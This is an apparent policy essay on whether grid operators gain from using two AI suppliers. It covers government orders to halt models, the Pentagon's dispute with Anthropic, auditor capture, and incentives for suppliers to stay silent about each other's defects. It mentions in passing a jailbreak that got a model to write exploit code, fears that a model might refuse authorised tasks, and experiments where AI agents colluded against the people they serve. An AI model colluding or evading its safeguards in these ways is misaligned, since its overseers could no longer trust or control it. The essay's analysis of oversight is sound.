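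Other laws let governments stop a service within their own territory. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a provider that refuses to correct a violation. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, though the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. British ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but these lapse within days unless Parliament approves them. Approved regulations last at most 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

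Governments' power to make a company change a model is less clear. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders ahead of others. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and the Commerce Department's rules let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply. It is unsettled whether a model with a safety limit removed counts as a new product. A similar question arose in 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to help unlock an iPhone. The FBI found another way in and dropped the case before higher courts could rule.

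China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 and Britain's emergency regulations allow the state to requisition property, but making engineers retrain a model goes further than that. China's generative AI rules come closer to compelling retraining, because they require a provider to correct illegal output, by retraining the model if necessary. The European Commission can demand new safeguards when a model poses a serious risk across the EU.

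Demands for data have a firmer legal basis and are often secret. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a warrant can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the server is abroad, and a court can forbid the company to tell its customer. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister, with a senior judge's approval, secretly order a communications company to maintain a way around its own encryption. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers in 2025 after reportedly receiving such an order. It is less certain how far the act covers AI suppliers.

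China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work and keep it secret. The law mentions their rights, but a company has little chance of enforcing them against the security services. In the EU, courts and prosecutors in one member state can order a service provider in another to produce electronic evidence, while national law still governs intelligence gathering. An operator might therefore never learn that a government had collected its grid data from both suppliers.

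### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to bar foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter cited national security but gave no details.

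Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) describes this as apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine work for people who defend computer systems. It said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, had found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

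The company ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. The government may also have been worried less about the vulnerabilities in the report than about what else the jailbreak might unlock. Fable 5 shared a model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed none of those stronger abilities.

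On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those services.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms for lifting the restrictions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

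The order to stop also led Anthropic to change its product by training a new filter, which it says blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during everyday coding. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. An operator that used Fable 5 to check its switching software could have found in July that some answers were coming from a model it had never tested for the job.

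### Which customers a second American supplier would have protected

A customer that depended on Fable 5 alone would have lost it for nearly three weeks, though a careful grid operator would hardly have trusted a three-day-old model with its switching. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so for many customers the cheapest protection was to keep one of them ready. A second American supplier would have protected customers who needed a capability that the older Claude models lacked but a rival's model had.

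OpenAI was soon under pressure too. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices wanted the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. About 20 companies received it the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". The general release followed on 9 July.

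This was a request, not an order. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, saying OpenAI did not need the government's permission. But OpenAI had just seen its rival lose two products overnight, which probably made the request hard to refuse. The request covered only a model that was not yet on sale, so a customer whose standby was GPT-5.5 could have kept using it.

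The government could have given OpenAI the same order it gave Anthropic, because both are American companies under the same export laws. Anthropic argued in its defence that GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the government's apparent reason for stopping Fable 5 also applied to GPT-5.5, which makes an order to both companies more plausible. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

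The table compares what happened with what would happen if a government ordered both American suppliers to switch off all their current models.

| Arrangement | Order of 12 June | Order covering all current models from both suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 alone | Service stops | Service stops |
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as standby | Opus 4.8 takes over | Service stops |
| Fable 5, with GPT-5.5 as standby | GPT-5.5 takes over | Service stops |
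| Joint approval by Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | Nothing can go ahead | Nothing can go ahead |
| Fable 5, with an open model on the operator's own computers as standby | The open model takes over | The open model takes over |

Customers outside the United States are the most exposed to such an order. If a supplier found a way to check users' nationality, it could keep serving Americans and cut off only foreign users. But the order could still affect American customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a deemed export can occur when a company's foreign employees or contractors use a controlled model, even indirectly, or when its systems send automated requests to the model. A US grid operator with one Canadian engineer in its control room might have to prevent her from using either supplier's models.

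### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government was the buyer. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn, it asked the company to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

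At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said that the department had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would treat the company as a danger to national security by designating it a supply chain risk and cutting it off from the department's partners. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

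Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, and made the designation formal on 3 March.

He relied on two separate laws, so two courts have reached different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under one law was illegal, and that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She found that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running inside a national security system. She also noted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier.

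The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. The law defines a supply chain risk partly in terms of someone manipulating a system to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that this meant sabotage by hostile actors, but the majority held that the company's motive did not matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised.

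Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive and deliberately subversive acts. CCIA, a technology trade association, raises a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they address different stages. Lin reasoned that Anthropic cannot interfere with a copy of Claude that the department is already running, while the appeals court was concerned with limits the company could build in before delivery. An operator that holds its own copy of a model prevents the supplier from switching it off, but the copy still contains any refusals the supplier trained into it.

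For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not ban the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

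### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon turned to other companies, including OpenAI and Google, and by May 2026 it had announced agreements with eight. Toh and Mullins write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that the new deals appear to give the military more control over how it uses the models. They quote Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying that the military's rules cannot be "in the hands of one private company".

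Signing the contracts was easier than replacing Claude, which was the first model of its kind on the military's classified networks. Eight months after the break, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. They cite reports that the Pentagon was using OpenAI's models more widely but struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In November, Michael said that the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities".

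Hegseth's "many other vendors" were therefore useful in a negotiation before they were ready to do the work. A grid operator that signs a contract with supplier B but never connects B's system to its control room would be in the same position. It could threaten to leave supplier A but could not switch to B during a storm.

The military could keep using Claude during the dispute partly because the government's version ran where Anthropic could neither see how the military used it nor enforce the contract's limits by technical means. If a supplier wants to stop, where its model runs can protect the buyer more than the number of suppliers the buyer has.

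### Why a second supplier makes both easier to pressure

A second supplier reduces how much one company's refusal costs the buyer. Suppose supplier A's system is worth $100 million a year to a buyer, supplier B's is worth $90 million, and switching costs $15 million. Without B, A's refusal costs the buyer $100 million a year. With B, it costs $25 million in the first year and $10 million a year after that. A therefore has much less power to insist on a limit, whether or not the limit is reasonable.

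If supplier A refuses a use it considers dangerous and supplier B accepts, A loses the business and the use goes ahead anyway. Both suppliers can foresee this, so each has a reason to give in, even if both would prefer to keep the limit. They could agree to refuse together, but the buyer might call that collusion, and a competition regulator might agree.

A large buyer can also remove the differences between its suppliers. In January 2026, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which would require all its suppliers to accept the same uses.

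One supplier's refusal can block a harmful task under joint approval, but not under standby, where a government needs only one willing supplier. Even so, a buyer that chose joint approval can usually abandon it or replace the supplier that refused. To protect the public from the buyer, rather than the buyer from its suppliers, a law or an outside body would have to require the second approval.

### Whether a government should be able to stop both suppliers

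A government has good reason to want power over every supplier. If a model could help criminals break into power stations, blocking it would achieve little while a rival sold an equally dangerous one. A grid operator would want the government to act, because its network would be among the targets. Anthropic cites an attack on power grids as an example of the most severe kind of jailbreak, and says governments should be able to block unsafe models. It objected to the June order because it wants such decisions to follow a process set by law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

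Speed is the main argument for acting without such a process. Attackers may use the model while officials wait for a full technical review. Unlike a successful attack on a grid, a mistaken order can be reversed, as the June order was. This argument supports a short emergency stop followed by a prompt review, but not withholding the reasons from the company that has to fix the problem.

The case for state power in military purchasing is that elected leaders, not a private company, should decide how a country fights. In April, an appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

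The strongest counterargument is that officials can use the same powers to punish suppliers. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and found no evidence that it genuinely feared sabotage. Hegseth could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. Barring contractors from all business with the company went much further, and showed every other supplier how the government might punish them for refusing.

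A company's refusal can also be a safeguard. If a government wanted to use AI for illegal surveillance, a supplier that refused would delay the plan and might make it public. That safeguard disappears when the government can force every supplier to comply. Forethought's advice to buy from several providers therefore offers little protection against a coup led by officials who can give orders to all of them.

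### Using a foreign supplier

A supplier in another country helps most when the operator uses it as a standby. Suppose each supplier has a 4% chance a year of receiving an order to stop. If both are in the same country, and half the orders that reach one also reach the other, the operator has a 2% chance a year of losing both. If they are in different countries and the orders are independent, that chance falls to 0.16%.

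Under joint approval, using a foreign supplier makes a stoppage more likely, because either government can block switching. With the same figures, the chance that at least one supplier stops rises from 6% to about 7.8%. A second government could also demand the operator's data.

The orders may not be independent. Allied governments share intelligence about dangerous models and could act together. A foreign supplier may also depend on technology that the first government controls. In 2019, the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese phone and network maker, on a trade blacklist that cut it off from American suppliers and software. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) compares the June order with that precedent. A European AI company that rents American cloud computers or needs a steady supply of Nvidia chips could be vulnerable in the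 same way, even if no American order names it.

Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued for more European AI, Sobhan reports. The June order would not have covered a European grid operator's European standby. An American operator has a harder choice, because its government might forbid it to send grid data to a foreign company. A Chinese supplier would be largely independent of Washington, but Beijing could demand the data, and American regulators would probably not allow it to be used.

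### Running an open model

An operator that downloads an openly available model and runs it on its own computers has no supplier that a government could order to cut off service. The copy keeps working if the developer closes, changes its terms or comes under new controls, and the grid data stays on site. A government could still ban further downloads, block updates from the developer or restrict the sale of replacement chips, but these measures would take months to affect the control room, giving the operator time to find an alternative.

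The protection has drawbacks. An open model may be less capable than the leading commercial ones, and the operator must maintain, secure and test it. A standby model will also fall behind unless someone replaces it from time to time. An open model from another country can fall under a ban on foreign technology, as a Chinese one might in the United States.

Hosting the model also means that the operator receives the order directly. Its own government can order it to stop using a model, disconnect a district or hand over its records, whichever suppliers it chooses. The operator would at least know about the order and could challenge it in court, whereas a supplier may be required to keep an order secret.

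## What if the regulators and auditors of both suppliers are captured?

If one captured overseer has cleared both suppliers, the operator has no good reason to trust either. Giving each supplier a separate overseer reduces this risk, as long as the overseers do not collude and no single political authority controls them. But most of the oversight that American states and AI companies announced in 2026 lets a supplier choose and pay its own auditor, which has led to lenient audits in other industries.

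A grid operator cannot inspect a supplier's training data or security itself, so it relies on a regulator or auditor who can. Suppose that 5% of AI systems have a dangerous defect, that defects in A's and B's systems are independent, and that an honest overseer catches 90% of defects while a captured one clears every system. If one honest overseer has cleared both systems, each has about a 0.5% chance of being defective, and the chance that both are is about 0.003%. If that overseer is captured, each system has a 5% chance of being defective, and the chance that both are is 0.25%, about 90 times as high. If B has a separate, honest overseer, the capture of A's overseer raises the chance that both are defective only to about 0.03%.

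An auditor may be lenient to keep a client, or an official in the hope of a job at the company, and bribery is rarely involved. A standard can be captured too. If engineers from both suppliers help write a safety test and leave out ice storms, an honest auditor who applies the test will pass both systems.

### What keeps an overseer honest

Jean Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, modelled an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the owner cannot see. He cannot forge evidence, but he can hide it, and the worker may pay him to do so. The owner can prevent this by making honesty worth more to the supervisor than the best bribe the worker could afford. For an AI supplier and its overseer, the condition is

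w ≥ k × G

G is what the supplier gains if the overseer hides a defect. k is how much the overseer values each dollar the supplier spends on a bribe. It is usually less than one because a promised job or consulting contract is an inefficient way to pay someone. w is how much better off the overseer is, leaving the bribe aside, if it reports the defect. It includes any reward for reporting and the penalty the overseer risks by staying silent, minus anything it loses by being honest.

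Suppose that a report of the defect would cost supplier A $40 million in lost sales, and that k is a quarter. A's best offer is then worth $10 million to the auditor. An auditor that stays silent has a 5% chance of being exposed and losing $60 million in fines and business, so w is $3 million. A can therefore bribe the auditor successfully for a little over $12 million.

A also benefits from being able to dismiss the auditor, because this makes silence more attractive without A offering anything. If the auditor expects to lose A's contract for reporting the defect, and the contract is worth $2 million in future profit, w falls to $1 million.

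### Dividing oversight between regulators

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied a firm that can bribe its regulators to conceal information about its costs. If two regulators each hold part of that information, and neither knows what the other has found, each can offer the firm less in return for a bribe than a single regulator who knows everything could. The government can then spend less to keep them honest.

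In a simplified version for supplier A, one regulator inspects the training records and finds no ice storms, while another tests the finished system and sees it fail in an ice storm. Hiding both findings is still worth $40 million to A. Hiding only one is worth perhaps $10 million, because the other would alert buyers to the problem. Each regulator knows that the other's report could reveal its silence. If this raises the risk of exposure from 5% to 10%, w rises to $6 million, and A has to spend at least $24 million to capture one regulator or $48 million to capture both. A would lose money either way.

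The protection fails if the regulators collude, because neither then fears the other's report. The risk of exposure falls back to 5%, and A can buy off both regulators for about $24 million. The protection also fails if hiding one finding is enough to save most of A's sales, because A then needs only one regulator. And if one minister can dismiss both regulators, A only needs to win over the minister. The minister may even want both suppliers cleared for his own reasons, such as a promise to modernise the grid before an election.

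### What France learned from using two auditors

Financial auditing offers the closest real test. France has required listed companies to hire two audit firms since the 1960s. The firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign a joint report.

*Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) found that companies were less likely to use accounting estimates to inflate their profits if one of their auditors was a Big Four firm, and less likely still if both were. But every company in the study had two auditors, so the result cannot show that two auditors are better than one. Companies with nothing to hide may also be more willing to hire Big Four firms.

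Comparisons with single audits are less encouraging. *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?* (André, Broye, Pong and Schatt, 2016) found that French companies paid more for their audits than British and Italian companies did, without a measurable gain in the quality of their accounts. Denmark dropped its joint-audit rule in 2005, and *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) linked joint audits to higher fees and found no clear difference in quality. All these studies inferred quality from patterns in published accounts, a rough measure that could miss a rare fraud only a second auditor would have caught.

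A second auditor can do harm. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye, 2014) presents a theoretical model in which a large firm and a small one share an audit, and each may leave work to the other. The company may also be able to play the two against each other and get the more lenient opinion.

French companies also choose and pay both of the auditors that the joint-audit rule requires, so both auditors have the same reason to please the client. This may partly explain why the second auditor has had so little visible effect. On the grid, two auditors for supplier A would add little if A had hired both.

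### When the audited company chooses and pays

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested what happens when the client loses that choice. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The experiment changed this for a random half of 473 plants. It assigned each plant's auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, it also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

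Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Under the new one, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants responded by polluting less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule.

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, provide a cleaner test of whether it matters who pays. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings until 1974, when it too began to charge issuers. Its ratings then rose to match those of Moody's,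 mostly for bonds with larger expected fees or weaker issuers.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. An issuer that disliked one agency's opinion could more easily go to another. More overseers protect the grid operator if each supplier has to satisfy all of them. But if a supplier needs only one approval and can choose who gives it, adding overseers can make oversight more lenient.

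### Who controls the new AI auditors

Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and the largest American AI companies made voluntary promises. The table shows who controls the overseer under each law and promise.

| | Who appoints | Who pays | Who may dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The audit rules do not say, which leaves the choice to the developer |
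| California SB 813 | A state agency approves verifiers, and a company may hire one | The company may pay | The agency can withdraw its approval, and the company can stop hiring the verifier |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register with the agency, and a company hires one | Usually the company | The agency can remove an auditor from the register, and the company can hire another |
| White House accord | The company | Not stated, so probably the company | Not stated, so probably the company |
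| Embedded evaluators | The company | Left to the company and the evaluator | The company, by ending access |

Illinois has the only compulsory audit of the five. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and develop the most computationally demanding models to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result.

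That rules out the crudest form of bribery, but the auditor still works under an annual contract with the developer, and the act does not expressly stop the developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year. The act also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether selling the developer consulting work would count as one.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows a safety framework that the developer wrote itself, so a developer with a weak framework can still pass an honest audit. The developer must give the auditor the necessary material but may forbid note-taking and copying. It may also redact the version that goes to the state, though it has to describe and justify what it removed. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can be up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence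 accountability bill*. A single penalty of that size is much less than the $40 million that hiding the defect was worth in the example above.

California regulates the auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that industry should not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But companies can still choose their auditors under both laws.

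SB 813 creates state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations, which the Government Operations Agency can suspend or remove for conflicts of interest (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). This matters for the no-bribe condition because an auditor that hides a defect for one supplier could lose its standing with every other client. The threat deters auditors only to the extent that the agency can discover what they hid.

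The same law requires the agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Engineers know where models fail, and rivals can challenge each other's claims. But if A's and B's engineers share a blind spot, or both want an easier test, the standard could have a weakness that affects every audit based on it.

California also dropped a proposal that would have made lenient approval more valuable. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), earlier drafts would have let the attorney general designate private regulators to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A certificate could therefore have saved a supplier a great deal in damages, raising G and with it the largest bribe the supplier could afford. Under the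 final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but not conclusive.

California's AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from doing audits for compliance with state law. It also forbids an auditor to seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version extended this ban to 12 months after the audit, but the digest of the final law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions only the period of the audit. A company could therefore hire a friendly auditor soon afterwards, and both sides can anticipate that reward without discussing it. The law is stricter about moves from the company to the auditor. An auditing firm may not assign someone who was responsible for the matter under audit at the company in the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

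The White House accord of September 2026 has the weakest controls on who oversees the companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message as "police yourselves".

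A board committee can protect an auditor from managers who want a favourable report, but its members still owe their loyalty to the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method, so A and B can use different auditors and methods, which is good for the operator. But the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so the auditors may all end up applying rules written by the companies they audit.

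Some companies have gone further and promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so in September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator inside a company can see far more than a customer can, but if the company has made only a promise, it can choose whom to admit and end their access after an awkward finding.

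California may make evaluators less dependent on the AI companies they assess. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert recommendations on placing state-approved verifiers inside the leading AI companies, Mondaq reports. The state could then decide which verifiers keep their posts. If only the state could revoke their access, verifiers would have less reason to please the company but more reason to please the governor.

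### How separate overseers can become one

None of these arrangements requires suppliers A and B to use different auditors. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, said that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News. If only a few have the technical skill, rivals will often share an auditor.

The two states could still act as separate overseers, because their officials answer to different voters. Governor JB Pritzker, who signed the Illinois law, said many in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). If he is right, state oversight gives the operator a second source of information. However, he is an interested party, and companies lobby state governments too.

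Rules meant to save companies from duplicate work could undo some of this separation. SB 813 requires California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits done for substantially similar requirements elsewhere, so a lenient report prepared for Illinois could also reassure California. Illinois can let a developer comply by following a federal law instead of the state's, provided the federal law requires equally strict audits and reports. The state can withdraw that option if the federal rules weaken, but until it notices, a captured federal overseer would mislead Illinois as well.

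Gujarat's experiment suggests a better way to use California's register of auditors. The state could pick each supplier's auditor from the register at random, pay the auditor from an industry levy, and have another firm repeat some of the tests. It could also bar the same firm from auditing both suppliers. This would cost more than letting suppliers choose, and random assignment works only if every firm on the register is competent.

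### Could a two-supplier rule entrench the incumbents?

If governments required critical services to buy AI from two suppliers, the two companies that already qualified could become very hard to displace. Both would want to keep the rule, and both would benefit from tests that newcomers found expensive to pass, which they could afford to lobby for. If an easier standard were worth $40 million to each company and lobbying for it cost $60 million, neither would pay for it alone, but both would gain by splitting the cost. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups manage this more easily than large ones, whose members are tempted to let others pay.

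The Illinois law gives the objection some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it, and lawmakers sought a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). Amendments on auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers.

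OpenAI replied that a law aimed at the most capable models leaves smaller companies free to grow. That reply is convincing for the audit law, because a start-up with no lawyers is unlikely to reach the law's threshold of $500 million in revenue. It is less convincing for a two-supplier rule, because any company that wanted to sell to the grid would have to qualify, whatever its size.

Support from large companies is also poor evidence that they have captured a law. Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, also supported the Illinois audits, and the amendments addressed some of its concerns too. The industry is also divided in its lobbying. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the Illinois audits. In California, OpenAI supported both new laws while the Business Software Alliance opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws*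 (2026).

A single supplier can lobby for lenient oversight without an ally, and no rival inside the control room has a reason to expose it. With two suppliers, B stands to win business if A's defect becomes public, so it has a motive to tell the regulator, unless the two have agreed to protect each other. But a rule that guarantees business to two suppliers would probably be worse than a market with many active ones.

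Much depends on how the government writes the rule. It could require two suppliers without naming them, let any company that passes the safety tests compete, and reopen one of the two contracts every few years. It could also let an openly available model running on the operator's own computers count as the second system, so the incumbents would have to compete with an option neither controls.

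## Could the two suppliers or their AI systems collude?

Two suppliers that check each other could collude by keeping quiet about each other's defects. An operator can make silence less profitable by rewarding the first company to report a defect, and by not assuring the two that they will keep working together for many years. Their AI systems might also collude without either company knowing. In some experiments, AI agents have coordinated against the interests of the people they serve, but there is little evidence about models from rival developers.

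### When silence pays

Suppose A and B review each other's switching plans, and each learns of a new defect in the other's system every year. If both keep quiet, each earns $5 million a year. If B reports A's defect while A keeps quiet, B wins some of A's work and earns $8 million that year. A then retaliates by reporting B's defects, and from the next year each earns $2 million a year because both have to pay for repairs.

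Let δ, the discount factor, be what a dollar of next year's expected profit is worth to B today. For B, permanent silence is worth

5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ)

and reporting now is worth

8 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 8 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Silence is worth at least as much as reporting when

δ ≥ (deviation payoff − silence payoff) / (deviation payoff − punishment payoff) = (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 0.5

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the same condition for two sellers who keep their prices high.

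B's discount factor, δ, depends on interest rates and on the chance that both companies keep their contracts. With interest at 5% and a 90% chance of another year together, δ is 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86, so silence can last. If the operator reopens the contracts so often that that chance falls to 50%, δ is about 0.48 and B does better to report. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee silence, because two companies that expect each other to report will both report, however patient they are.

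The operator can also make reports confidential. If A finds out about B's report with probability ρ, and otherwise suspects nothing, Keppo and colleagues' model gives a stricter condition for silence:

δ ≥ (deviation − silence) / (deviation − silence + ρ × (silence − punishment))

With these payoffs and δ at 0.86, B reports if A has less than about a one-in-six chance of finding out. Keeping the chance that low is hard with only two suppliers, because A will suspect B whenever the operator learns of a defect. The operator could run its own tests so that A can't tell where the information came from.

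### Rewards for the first to report

A reward for reporting raises the deviation payoff. If the operator pays $3 million for the first report, the threshold rises from 0.5 to (11 − 5)/(11 − 2), or about 0.67, which is still too low to tempt a company whose δ is 0.86. By reporting, B would lose $3 million a year in future profit, worth about $18 million today, and gain $3 million at once, before any reward. The reward therefore has to exceed about $15 million.

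The reward could come from the other supplier's fine. *Divide et Impera*, a study of how to reward informers, proposes that the first party to report enough information should receive the fines paid by all the others. A $16 million fine on A would then be enough to get B to report. If the operator paid the reward itself, A and B could take turns reporting each other and share the money, but they gain nothing as a pair when one supplier's reward comes from the other's fine.

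Competition authorities usually offer only leniency, a reduced fine or none for a company that confesses. Harrington (2008) points out that this makes cheating on a cartel more attractive, because a company can cheat and apply for leniency at the same time. Suppose an authority has a 10% chance each year of discovering the silence and fining each company $10 million. The expected fine lowers the silence payoff to $4 million and, if the company that reports gets no leniency, the deviation payoff to $7 million. The threshold is 0.6 without leniency and 0.67 with it, so two patient companies could still keep quiet.

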